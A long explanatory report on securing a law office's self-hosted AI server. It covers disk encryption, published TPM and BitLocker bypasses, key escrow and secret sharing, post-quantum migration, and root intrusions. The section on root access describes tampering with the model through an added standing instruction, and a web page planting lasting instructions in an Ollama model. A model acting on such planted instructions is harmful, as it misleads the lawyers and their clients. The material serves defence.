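Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on a drive with a data key. The computer holds this key in memory while it uses the drive and loses it when the power goes off. A thief who steals a server that is off therefore can't read the data unless they can make the server produce the key again. If the drive isn't encrypted, the thief can plug it into another computer and read everything. The login password doesn't prevent this, because only the operating system on the stolen drive checks it.

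Stealing a server normally turns it off, because the burglar has to unplug it. But a laptop keeps running on its battery, and so does a server connected to a backup battery.

A sleeping computer keeps its programs and documents in memory, along with the data key. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, can require a PIN at start-up, but not on waking from sleep, according to Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures*. Hibernation is safer for anyone who uses a PIN, because it locks the drive. A thief can also restart a sleeping machine into another operating system and search what is left in memory for the key. Researchers demonstrated this "cold-boot" attack in 2008. *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities* (Afonin, 2026) reports that a version from 2018 still works on many sleeping laptops. Afonin writes for Elcomsoft, which sells software for getting into seized computers.

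If the computer is running, its drive is already unlocked, even when the screen is locked. In November 2026 a researcher published FastUnlock, a way to run programs on a locked Windows computer without signing in. An attacker could use it to create an administrator account, according to Ferreira's *New Windows 11 lock screen zero-day unlocks BitLocker-protected PCs* (2026). By 22 November Microsoft had released no fix and nobody had reported an attack, according to KBY Technologies' *Windows FastUnlock Lock-Screen Bypass*. A start-up PIN keeps a thief from reaching the lock screen if the computer was off when it was stolen, but it doesn't help if the computer was on.

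Some attacks on a running machine bypass the lock screen. Afonin describes a circuit board costing under $200 that plugs into an expansion slot and reads the computer's memory directly. On Windows, a setting called Kernel DMA Protection blocks most such attacks. Disk encryption does not stop them, or malware that arrives while the drive is unlocked.

### From a passphrase to a key

The encryption program generates a random data key and encrypts it with a wrapping key computed from the owner's passphrase. It stores the encrypted data key on the drive. The office can therefore change its passphrase without re-encrypting terabytes of files. A thief can copy the drive and try passphrases on other hardware, with no limit on wrong guesses.

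The program makes the wrapping key slow to compute, which delays the owner by a second or two at start-up but forces the thief to repeat the whole computation for every guess. It combines the passphrase with a salt, a random value stored on the drive, and runs the result through a hash function many times, about a million in BitLocker. The salt prevents the thief from using a table of answers prepared in advance. LUKS, the usual disk encryption on Linux, now uses a function called Argon2 by default, which also needs a lot of memory for each guess, so a graphics card can't run as many at once.

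According to Afonin, an Nvidia RTX 3090, an older graphics card, can try roughly 3,000 BitLocker passwords a second. An ordinary burglar would need more than 300 of these cards to try a million a second, so assuming that speed is cautious.

| Passphrase | Possibilities | Average time at a million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorable password, 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 9 minutes |
| Four random words | 3.7 quadrillion | 58 years |
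| Six random words | 221 sextillion (2.21 × 10²³) | 3.5 billion years |

The first row uses 30 bits, the top of the 20 to 30 bit range that ArchWiki's *Clevis* gives for passwords people can easily remember. The other two rows assume words drawn at random from a list of 7,776, one for each possible roll of five dice. Four words allow 7,776⁴ combinations. On average the thief finds the right one halfway through, after 1.8 quadrillion guesses, which takes 1.8 billion seconds, or 58 years. Each additional word multiplies the time by 7,776. These estimates don't apply to a song lyric, or to a client's name followed by a year, because guessing programs try those first.

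A four-word passphrase is enough against most thieves, but a thief can keep a copy of the drive while computers improve. If guessing speed doubled every two years, guessing that would take 58 years at today's speed would take about nine. Client files can stay sensitive for longer than that, so six words are the better choice for a law office.

### A server that has to start by itself

A power cut or an update can restart the server when nobody is there to type the six-word passphrase, which leaves the disk locked. Flatcar's *Setting up LUKS disk encryption*, a guide for a version of Linux used on servers, explains that servers that restart unattended have to unlock automatically, and that this is hard to secure against someone with prolonged physical access.

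The usual solution is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a separate chip or part of the processor's firmware. As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of start-up software before running it and records the result in the TPM. Fedora Magazine's *Automatically decrypt your disk using TPM2* describes how Clevis, a Linux tool, stores a disk secret that the TPM releases only if these records match the ones from set-up. If a thief starts the server from a USB stick, the records change and the TPM does not release the secret.

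But if a thief takes the whole machine and switches it on normally, the TPM releases the key and the drive unlocks, just as it does in the office. Only the login screen then protects the files.

| Method | Starts with nobody there | Thief has only the drive | Thief has the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed passphrase | No | Must guess the passphrase | Must guess the passphrase |
| TPM alone | Yes | Cannot read it | Drive unlocks; one flaw before or at the login screen may expose it |
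| TPM with PIN | No | Cannot read it | Must guess the PIN, and the TPM limits wrong guesses |
| Key from another machine on the network | Yes | Cannot read it | Cannot read it without the other machine |

Unlocking the disk with a key from the network suits a server that never moves. Microsoft's *Locking up Your BitLocker* suggests this method for fixed workstations as an alternative to a PIN, and Clevis does something similar on Linux with a small server program called Tang. The law office could run Tang on a cheap computer in a locked cupboard on another floor, and disconnect that computer as soon as anyone noticed a theft. The method fails if the burglar takes both machines or reconnects the stolen one to the office network. Anyone who copies the key server's private key can unlock every machine that depends on it, as Afonin notes of Microsoft's version.

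Microsoft's *Protect BitLocker from Pre-Boot Attacks*, written in the Windows 8.1 era, calls a start-up PIN "unacceptable in the modern IT world" because nobody can use a remote computer until someone reaches it and types the PIN. This is a strong objection for a company with 500 servers, but a five-person office can usually wait until Monday morning for someone to type it. If a lawyer needs the model at the weekend, a Linux server can run a small remote-login program before it unlocks the disk, so the lawyer can type the passphrase from home.

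The program that asks for the disk passphrase sits on an unencrypted part of the drive. Without a TPM, a contractor left alone with the server could replace that program with one that records what the lawyer types, though a burglar is unlikely to do this. A TPM can detect the change and withhold the key, which is a good reason to use one together with a PIN.

### Published ways past a TPM without a PIN

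When the TPM is a separate chip, it sends the key to the processor over wires on the motherboard, often unencrypted. An attacker can attach probes to those wires and record the key as the machine starts. Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) puts the cost of the equipment at €140. Afonin cites a demonstration on a Lenovo laptop that took 43 seconds once the probes were in place. Updates cannot fix machines already sold, but a TPM inside the processor has no such exposed wires.

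The bitpixie attack needs no probes. An older version of the program that starts Windows left the key in memory in some circumstances. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but a thief can supply the old version, which most computers still accept because it carries a genuine Microsoft signature. According to Afonin, the attack takes about five minutes and still worked in May 2026 on fully updated Windows 11 machines without a PIN.

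The full remedy is to make each computer reject the certificate behind those old signatures. Afonin expected the certificate's expiry in October 2026 to force this change eventually. Expiry alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835 (OS Builds 26200.6899 and 26100.6899)* (2025) says that devices without the newer certificates will continue to start normally. Microsoft warns that rejecting the old certificate also stops older recovery disks and installation media from working, and advises organisations to test one device of each type first. The office's contractor therefore has to check that the server rejects the old certificate instead of assuming that an update made the change.

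Windows' recovery system, a small separate copy of Windows that can open the encrypted drive to repair the main copy, also had flaws. *BitUnlocker* (Leviev, 2025) describes four that a Microsoft team found. In one, the computer checked the hash of the genuine recovery system and then started a different one that the attacker had placed beside it. Microsoft fixed all four in July 2025, but a thief can get around at least some of the fixes with the old-version trick.

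In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published YellowKey, another attack through the recovery system, which affected Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. It needs only a USB stick and a sequence of key presses. Microsoft released a fix on 10 June, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft provides mitigation for “YellowKey” BitLocker bypass flaw (CVE-2026-45585)* (2026). Microsoft states in its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) that the attack doesn't work against a TPM with a PIN. Nightmare Eclipse claims to have an unpublished version that does.

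A related attack, RAM Leak, can copy individual files from an encrypted Windows drive. Afonin reports that Microsoft rated it low priority and doesn't plan to fix it. Setting a PIN stops the attack because the computer then can't unlock the drive without it.

Linux, which many model servers run, has had similar problems. Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption with TPM* (2023) describes how an attacker could take control of an Ubuntu 20.04 machine during start-up and then have the TPM unlock the disk. In January 2025 a developer known as oddlama published a broader attack on automatic LUKS unlocking. A thief replaces the encrypted part of the drive with a lookalike, which the genuine start-up software opens, running the thief's program. Because the start-up software is unchanged, the TPM still releases the real key. With preparation, ten minutes' access is enough, according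 to the opening of oddlama's article, quoted in inks' *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* (2025). The attack worked on two popular set-ups, one on Fedora and one on NixOS.

The defence is to record in the TPM which volume the computer has just opened, so that a program on a lookalike volume can't obtain the key. This must be configured, so an office that set up its server before 2025 shouldn't expect an update to have done it. It is harder to get right with several encrypted drives, and a model server often has a second one for its weights. The TPM encryption built into Ubuntu did not support Nvidia graphics cards in 2025. Its developers expected to add support in the 2026 release and suggested using Clevis until then.

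### How long a PIN lasts

A six-digit PIN has only a million possibilities, so it depends on the TPM to limit wrong guesses. Under Microsoft's documented settings, the TPM locks after 32 failures and then allows one more try every ten minutes, so trying every PIN would take 19 years.

Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, cut that to 20 days. A TPM inside the processor stores an encrypted count of failed guesses on a separate memory chip. The team couldn't read or edit the count, but they could copy it before guessing, and restoring that copy after every restart gave them 32 new guesses. Newer computers try to detect old copies by using counters that only go up. But AMD's firmware never checked that the counter had risen, and Winbond memory chips revealed their secret key when the voltage dropped briefly. Two AMD desktops had no such counters, so restoring the old copy was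 enough, which may matter to an office that builds its server from desktop parts.

The test was easier than a real theft because the researchers had set the PIN themselves and started guessing 235 numbers below it. The 20 days is therefore a projection from a measured speed of 34 guesses a minute. Even so, the BitLocker test used an Intel laptop, and its result made out of date Afonin's judgement in May that an Intel machine with a PIN was "practically a wall".

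AMD has confirmed the flaw and plans to fix most affected chips by February 2027, according to *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (The Hacker News, 2026). The article found no reports of attacks outside the laboratory. Machines with the Winbond chips need new hardware, according to *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026).

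Owners can choose a longer PIN now. Werling and colleagues calculate that eight digits would raise the longest time a thief needs to guess it from 20 days to six years. BitLocker also allows letters in PINs, and eight random letters and digits would take up to about 157,000 years at the same guessing speed. A separate attack on AMD processors from roughly 2019 to early 2022 extracts the TPM's own secret, which lets the thief guess without any limit. An office with one of these processors should choose a PIN as strong as a passphrase.

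### Copies in other places

Full-disk encryption protects only the drives on which the owner has turned it on. Someone who sets up a model server may leave a larger second drive unencrypted because it holds only public weights. When the document index outgrows the first drive, they may move it to the second, and later move the logs there too. llama.cpp's server can also save its working state for a conversation to a file, so that it doesn't have to process a long contract twice, and an owner with limited space may well put those files on the unencrypted drive.

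When memory fills up, the operating system moves some of the data in memory to a swap file or swap partition. A prompt can end up there even if the inference server never saves chats. On Linux, the contractor can encrypt the swap partition with a random key that the computer discards at every restart. On Windows, the hibernation file may contain the data key, according to Afonin, so the file needs to stay on an encrypted drive.

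The graphics card's memory holds the weights and the conversations in progress. Like ordinary memory, it loses its contents without power. A thief who unplugs the server therefore gets nothing from it, and neither does someone who buys the card second-hand.

Retired disks are a greater risk than stolen ones because nobody has to break in to get one. A failed drive may go back to its maker under warranty, and deleting the files first is often impossible or ineffective. Solid-state drives write new data to fresh cells and may leave old versions of a file behind. If the office encrypted the drive before storing anything on it, destroying every copy of the key makes this leftover data unreadable. Encrypting a drive already in use may leave some old data unencrypted.

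BitLocker also exposes its key while it is suspended, for instance during a firmware update. Windows stores a readable key on the drive so that the computer can restart without help, and normally removes it after the next successful start. If the update fails and the contractor sends the machine away for repair, anyone who handles the drive can decrypt it.

### What the data is worth to a thief

Public weights are worth almost nothing to a thief, but weights that the office has trained on its own cases are worth more because they may contain client information. That training often produces a small add-on file instead of a new copy of the whole model, and the file is easy to overlook when deciding what to encrypt. Extracting client information from it takes skill, and the results may be incomplete or wrong.

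The document index usually stores its passages as ordinary text, so a thief who gets past the encryption can search it for names and account numbers. The office should protect the index and chat history before any model weights. A thief can also use access tokens to enter the office's mail account without anyone's password, so the office should cancel them on the day of a theft, even if it trusts its encryption.

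### Storeroom or data centre

Renting a server in a data centre greatly reduces the risk of burglary, because a thief has to get past the guards and then find the right machine among thousands. But the hosting company's staff can reach the drives, and the company decides what happens to them when the rental ends. Flatcar's guide also mentions attackers who obtain a snapshot, a copy of the disk made without removing the drive. Encryption with a passphrase that only the office knows protects retired drives and disk snapshots. It doesn't protect the memory of a running virtual machine, which the hosting company can normally copy.

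The available figures don't show how large the difference is. *BitUnlocker* (Leviev and Ben Simon, 2025), the conference slides for the Microsoft research, quotes claims that a laptop disappears every 53 seconds and that one in ten gets stolen. These claims are hard to reconcile. One theft every 53 seconds is about 595,000 a year, and if that amounted to a tenth of all laptops over a four-year life, only 24 million laptops would be in use. Neither claim covers servers, which are heavier and seldom leave the building.

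Insurers could count how many servers per thousand are stolen each year from offices and from data centres, and record whether the thief took the whole machine or only its drives. Those figures would show how often an office needs its encryption, but not how often thieves try to read the data. To measure that, researchers could ask self-hosters to keep a decoy password on their encrypted drives and set it to raise an alarm when someone uses it. If one office server in 200 is stolen each year, 10,000 volunteers with one server each would lose about 50 a year. Alarms from several of those would be strong evidence that thieves can and do get past the encryption. If no alarms went off, that would be weaker evidence of safety, because a thief might read the files without trying the password.

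## Who should hold the keys: the risk of loss against the risk of disclosure

If a law office encrypts its files with a passphrase of six random words, a burglar can't guess the passphrase, but the office will lose access to the files if everyone there forgets it. The office can prevent that by keeping copies of the passphrase, but someone could steal a copy or get it with a court order. How many copies to keep, and who should hold them, depends on whether losing the files would hurt the office more than having someone else read them.

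### One data key, several wrapping keys

An encrypted drive has one data key but can have several wrapping keys, any one of which unlocks the drive. Each wrapping key encrypts its own copy of the data key, and the encryption program stores these encrypted copies on the drive. On the office's server, the passphrase might open one copy, the TPM a second, and a long recovery key printed on paper a third.

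Changing the passphrase replaces only one of these small copies, so it takes a few seconds on a drive of any size. Re-encrypting four terabytes at 200 megabytes a second would take more than five hours.

Changing the passphrase does not change the data key, so a contractor who copied that key from the running server's memory can still read the drive. So can anyone who knows the old passphrase and saved the old encrypted copy of the data key. An office worried about either case has to re-encrypt the whole drive with a new data key.

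### Which keys are worth copying

A self-hosted system has at least four kinds of key besides the one for the disk, and losing them has very different consequences.

| Key | If the office loses it | If someone else gets a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | The files on the drive are gone, unless there is a backup | They can read the drive if they also get hold of it |
| Backup | Every backup made with it is useless | They can read any backup they can reach, including files long since deleted from the server |
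| Server certificate, which proves the server's identity to the laptops | The contractor makes a new one | They can impersonate the server and collect prompts and passwords |
| Agent credentials | The office issues new ones | They can use the mail account and other tools until the office cancels the credentials |
| Update signing | The server rejects new updates until someone installs a new public key | They can sign a malicious update that the server accepts |

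The developers of Linux and Ollama hold the private keys that sign their software. The office has its own signing key only if the contractor signs scripts or settings before installing them.

Only the disk and backup keys need spare copies. The office can replace the others quickly, so a spare would add a risk of theft and save almost no work. The backup key matters most, because an office that loses its disk key can still restore its files from a good backup. If the only backup key is stored on the server, a fire that destroys the server also destroys the key, and the office can't decrypt its backup to recover the files.

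### Microsoft and the laptops in Guam

Key escrow means leaving a copy of a key with someone else so the owner can recover it. Many Windows users do this without choosing to, because Windows uploads BitLocker's recovery key to Microsoft's servers by default during set-up. Microsoft gave the FBI the recovery keys for three laptops, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026), which draws on reporting by Forbes. The FBI had a search warrant and was investigating alleged fraud in Guam's pandemic unemployment programme. Forbes found no earlier publicly known case.

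Microsoft told Forbes that it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year and can't meet many of them because the users never uploaded a key. Schneier (2026) writes in *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* that Microsoft enables the FBI to decrypt data 20 times a year, a figure that is too high if Microsoft's account is right.

Twenty requests a year is very few for software on so many computers. More people than that surely forget a password or replace a motherboard each year, and some of them would lose everything without an uploaded key. Microsoft also can't use the recovery key to read a laptop remotely, because whoever uses the key also needs the drive. But the average risk across all Windows users is a poor guide to the risk for a law office, whose clients may be the people under investigation. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union also worries that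 governments with poor human rights records will make the same demands.

Critics of Microsoft, including the cryptographer Matt Green, argue that the company could store recovery keys in a form it can't read, as Apple does for some backups. The user's device would encrypt the recovery key before uploading it. Microsoft then couldn't have supplied a usable key in response to the warrant, but users would have to keep the secret that decrypts the recovery key, and Microsoft couldn't help anyone who lost that secret.

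The office's Linux server doesn't upload its key anywhere, but the lawyers' Windows laptops may have uploaded theirs to Microsoft. A lawyer who doesn't want Microsoft to hold a working key can delete the old recovery key from BitLocker and create a new one to keep on paper. This takes seconds because a recovery key is only a wrapping key, and Microsoft's copy will no longer open the drive.

### An election that nobody could count

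The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, made the opposite mistake in 2025. It held its annual election with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result, so no two trustees could read individual votes or decide the outcome. One trustee then permanently lost a private key, and the result could not be decrypted. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, which Gutmann reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (2025).

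*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that IACR voided the election and decided to repeat it, this time letting any two of the three trustees decrypt the result. One reader objected that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Another suggested five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt.

The association could ask its members to vote again, but a law office that has lost the only key to its backups can't ask its clients to recreate ten years of case files after a fire. If some of the world's best cryptographers can lose a key they knew was irreplaceable, a five-person office should assume it will lose one too.

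### How two people out of three can restore a key

Threshold sharing splits a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can restore the key, but any fewer reveal nothing about it. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 42. The office picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates 42 + 17x for x = 1, 2 and 3. It works modulo 97, meaning it divides each result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The three shares are 59, 76 and 93.

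If the first and third holders meet, they know the line passes through 59 at x = 1 and 93 at x = 3. It rises by 34 over two steps, so the slope is 17. Going back one step from 59 gives the secret, 59 − 17 = 42. Any other pair of holders gets the same answer.

A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because every secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one slope and all slopes were equally likely. If the share is 59, for example, the secret could be 10 with a slope of 49, or 80 with a slope of 76, since 80 + 76 is 156 and subtracting 97 leaves 59. Real programs do the same with a prime number large enough for a 256-bit key. To require three holders instead of two, they replace the line with a parabola.

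Cutting up the passphrase itself doesn't work, because each person can guess the part they lack. Suppose the office divides its six words into three pairs and gives each person two of the pairs, so that any two people have all six words. Each person then lacks only two words, which leaves 7,776², or about 60 million, possibilities. At a million guesses a second, trying them all takes about a minute.

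Shamir's method protects the key only while it is in pieces. The whole key is exposed to whoever splits it and to the computer that puts it back together, so the office should do both on a machine without a network connection. More elaborate systems let each trustee do part of the decryption, so that nobody assembles the key. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira warn in *REACTIVE*, a study of trustees in elections, that such systems are much harder to check. They found that one of the few published designs for generating a key this way was insecure if most of the trustees were dishonest.

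### The odds of losing a key or leaking it

Suppose each holder of a key or a share has a 5% chance per year of losing it and a 1% chance per year of letting someone copy it, independently of the other holders.

| Arrangement | Chance that the office can't recover the key | Chance that an outsider can |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| Three shares, all needed | 14.3% | 0.0001% |
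| Three shares, any two needed | 0.725% | 0.03% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.001% |

If each copy or share of the key independently has a 5% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of leaking, the choice of scheme determines the overall risk. With three full copies, the office loses the key only if all three are lost (0.05³), but an outsider needs just one, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99³. IACR's original rule required all three shares, so the chance of loss is 1 − 0.95³ and the chance of a leak is 0.01³. When any two of three shares are enough, the office loses the key if two or more shares are lost, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³. The chance of a leak is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³.

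A two-of-three split is less likely than a single key to be lost or leaked. Compared with three full copies, it leaks about a hundredth as often but fails to restore the key 58 times as often. Three full copies are therefore the better choice only if a loss would be more than about four times as bad as a leak. That may be true of family photographs but is rarely true of client files, although a leaked disk key does no harm until somebody also gets the disk.

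These figures are correct only if the holders lose or leak their shares independently, which is often not the case. Suppose that one percentage point of each share's 5% risk of loss comes from a fire in the office where all three holders keep their shares. The chance of losing the key when two of three shares are needed then doubles to about 1.5%. A shared cause raises the chance of a leak even more. If half of each share's 1% risk of a leak comes from a flaw in a password manager that all three holders use, the chance of the key leaking rises from 0.03% to 0.5%, which is only half the risk with a single, unsplit key.

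Benaloh and colleagues describe the same problem in elections, where trustees typically all run identical software and press the buttons they're told to. A law office can do better with little effort. One partner could keep a share on paper at home, another could store one in a password manager, and the firm's accountant could hold the third in a safe. Including the accountant also makes collusion less likely, because two partners in a dispute with the third could otherwise open everything. Splitting the key doesn't protect the office against a court order, since a judge can compel the firm to combine its shares.

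The 5% and 1% are invented, and real rates would make the choice much easier. Microsoft could provide some of them by publishing how many people a year unlock a drive with an uploaded recovery key, alongside the number of legal demands it complies with. For self-hosters, researchers could ask a random sample to produce the keys to their oldest backups. If 5% couldn't, researchers would need a sample of about 1,800 to estimate that share to within one percentage point.

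### When keys or their holders need replacing

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one, on a schedule or after an incident. It works best for keys that grant access. If the office replaces its agent's mail token every month, a stolen token stops working within a month. Microsoft had stopped replacing old signing keys before Storm-0558 used one from 2016 to read customers' email in 2023.

Rotating a backup key is riskier. Old backups still need the old key, so an office that makes a new key every year and keeps backups for seven years has to keep seven keys. If it discards one, it can no longer read the backups made with that key. Rotation also can't protect a backup that a thief has already copied along with its key. The office should replace its backup key when someone who knew it leaves, but should rarely do so otherwise.

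Shares are easier to replace because the key can stay the same. Suppose the paralegal holds the share 59 and leaves for a rival firm. The two remaining holders restore the secret, 42, and draw a new line through it with a slope of 22. The new shares are 64, 86 and 11. If the paralegal combines the old 59 with the new second share, 86, the result is 32 instead of 42. The remaining holders must destroy their old shares, because any two old shares still give 42.

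Regular checks matter as much as the split. If nobody checks the shares for five years, each has a 23% chance of being lost, and the office has a 13% chance of being unable to restore the key. If the holders check their shares every year and replace any that are missing, the five-year chance of being unable to restore the key falls to about 3.6%. At the same time, they can test that the restored key opens a backup.

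The same arrangement also lets an office recover the key if its usual holder dies. In many small offices only one person knows the passphrase, and the practice may need its files most urgently in the week after that person's death. A sealed envelope with a colleague works, but the colleague can open it at any time. If recovering the key takes two shares out of three, the survivors can do it together, but no single holder can use the key early. Each share should come with a note explaining what it opens, which program made it and who holds the others. Otherwise an executor may not recognise the share and may throw it away.

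### Key services and customer-held keys

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out key services that can take over much of this work. The provider keeps a wrapping key in hardware that can use the key but won't export it. When the office's server starts, it sends its encrypted data key to the service, which checks the server's login, decrypts the data key and sends it back. The provider guards against losing the wrapping key and records each request. After a burglary, the office can use any computer to block the key before the thief connects the stolen server to the internet.

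The service greatly reduces the risk of loss but brings back an outside party that self-hosting was meant to remove. The provider may receive an order to decrypt the data key, as Microsoft received one for the recovery keys, although whoever obtained the order would also need the office's drive. The server can't restart during an internet outage or a dispute over an unpaid bill, so the office would still need its own recovery key.

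Cloud providers offer customer-held keys to customers who don't want the provider to control access to their stored data. The customer keeps the wrapping key on its own system or with a third company, and the provider must send that system a request whenever it opens a stored file. The customer can refuse the request if it suspects a problem. But the provider still handles plain text whenever its software works on the file, and if the customer loses the key, it loses the data. This arrangement suits a bank with staff to run a key system, but the law office would pay for a provider and still do much of the work of self-hosting.

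### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

All these arrangements assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key. A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 makes that less certain for some kinds of cryptography. While testing unreleased models, the companies' researchers found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which can't be removed by fixing a program's code. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to the new post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

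The US government hasn't identified the affected standards either, and neither it nor the companies have disclosed whether the discovery weakens them or breaks them completely, according to Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. He doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

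A second piece of research from the same week has caused confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures). According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes a theoretical quantum attack on those standards, while the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The joint statement describes the newly disclosed weaknesses as unrelated to this work. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in the standards.

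### Which keys could be affected

Much of today's internet security uses elliptic curves, a family of mathematical structures that allow short keys. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) thinks the discovery probably concerns the common 256-bit curves. His evidence is the list of algorithms that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for in their systems, which includes those curves but not larger ones or RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

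Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure that the list reflects a new attack, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA. The list would probably look much the same without one. That is a good objection, and Matishak and Martin note in *Feds* (2026) that the guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken.

*FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the research told the Financial Times it did not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. This is somewhat reassuring, but Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Valsorda's guess is plausible but unconfirmed, and Hurst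 agrees with Valsorda about what to do next.

The disk is probably the law office's smallest concern, because disk encryption normally relies on AES, a cipher that uses neither elliptic curves nor RSA. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a better attack on AES, but only on a shortened version that no production system uses. Shamir's sharing is safer still, because a single share contains no information about the secret, so no mathematical discovery could recover the secret from it. Some backup programs do encrypt the data key with an elliptic-curve or RSA key, so the contractor should check which method the office's program uses.

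Connections are more exposed, because a laptop and the server usually agree on an HTTPS session key with an elliptic curve. Someone who records the traffic today could decrypt it after learning how to break the curve, and an update next year wouldn't protect the recording. Self-hosting helps a little, because requests from the five desks never leave the building, while prompts to a provider cross the internet. A lawyer who works from home over an old VPN loses this advantage.

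Someone who can forge signatures could impersonate the server, sign in with a copy of the contractor's login key or approve a malicious update. Old signatures don't become dangerous the way recorded traffic does, because a forger has to act while computers still accept the weak key. Adding a new key doesn't remove the risk until each computer stops accepting the old one.

### Changing the algorithm

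Valsorda recommends starting with connections. Current software widely supports a hybrid method that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Private certificates should move to ML-DSA or, if the software doesn't support that yet, to RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits or a larger elliptic curve. The contractor should also update OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins to Linux servers, and replace the login keys.

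The computer scientist Steven Bellovin doubts that most people need to hurry. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he observes that the NSA protects some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas few people mind if someone reads their shopping history in 2101. A law office falls in between, because most contracts stop being sensitive within a few years but an adoption file or a trade secret may not. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, advises ordinary users to keep their software up to date.

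That advice is easier to follow with a provider, which does most of the updating. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The self-hosting office has to update its own proxy, VPN and remote-login program, and some older equipment may be impossible to update. Hurst recommends asking a vendor, before buying a device, how to replace the algorithm that checks its firmware, so that the office can choose another device if the replacement requires a new circuit board.

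NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography, and Bellovin's history shows why. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, and ten years later it advised those who hadn't moved not to spend much on doing so. If Valsorda is right, some who followed the 2005 advice now have to leave the curves they adopted, even though RSA is still acceptable for a time.

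The newest algorithms may fail too. Anthropic's July research significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. An office that switches to ML-KEM and ML-DSA should therefore expect to switch again one day. The contractor can prepare by listing which algorithm each connection, certificate and backup uses, and by choosing programs that let users change the algorithm in the settings.

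## Malware with root access, and logs it cannot rewrite

A strong passphrase and well-kept keys protect the law office's files from someone who steals the server, but not from an intruder who gains root access while it is running, because the server has to unlock its drives to work.

### What an intruder can do with root access

The operating system decrypts files for any program that has permission to read them, and root access gives permission to read almost everything. The intruder can therefore copy the document index and chat history as if the disk were not encrypted. They can also read the server's memory, which holds the current prompts, the weights, the private key for the server's certificate, the agent's access tokens and the disk's data key.

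An intruder on a running server can collect each new question as the lawyers ask it, so the damage grows until somebody notices, whereas a stolen drive contains only what the office saved before the theft.

The intruder can also change the model's answers. Adding a one-line standing instruction to overlook certain clauses is easier than retraining the model. Ollama stores such instructions separately from the weights, so the hash of the weights would still match the developer's. Some flaws allow this without root access. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a web page could plant lasting instructions in an Ollama model on a Windows computer running NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for agents.

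The contractor can't detect any of this reliably with checks that run on the same server. An intruder can replace the program that computes hashes with one that always prints the expected hash. A more careful intruder can alter the core of the operating system so that the hashing program receives the original file while the inference server receives the changed one. For a reliable check, the contractor has to connect the drive to a clean computer and compute the hashes there. Reading a 17.5-gigabyte model at 500 megabytes a second takes 35 seconds.

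### Keys in a chip, checks at start-up and separate machines

A TPM or a plug-in security key can hold a private key that never leaves the chip, so even an intruder with root access can't copy it. When a program needs a signature, it sends the chip a hash and gets the signature back. The intruder can request signatures too, and so log in wherever the server can. They lose this ability when the contractor removes them from the server, whereas a key copied from an ordinary file stays useful until somebody replaces it.

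Anything the intruder signed in the meantime, such as a malicious update or a login certificate that lasts a year, remains valid. Some security keys sign only when a person touches them, which limits the number of signatures, but malware can substitute a different request for the one the person thinks they are approving. A chip also can't protect a key it hands over, such as the disk's data key.

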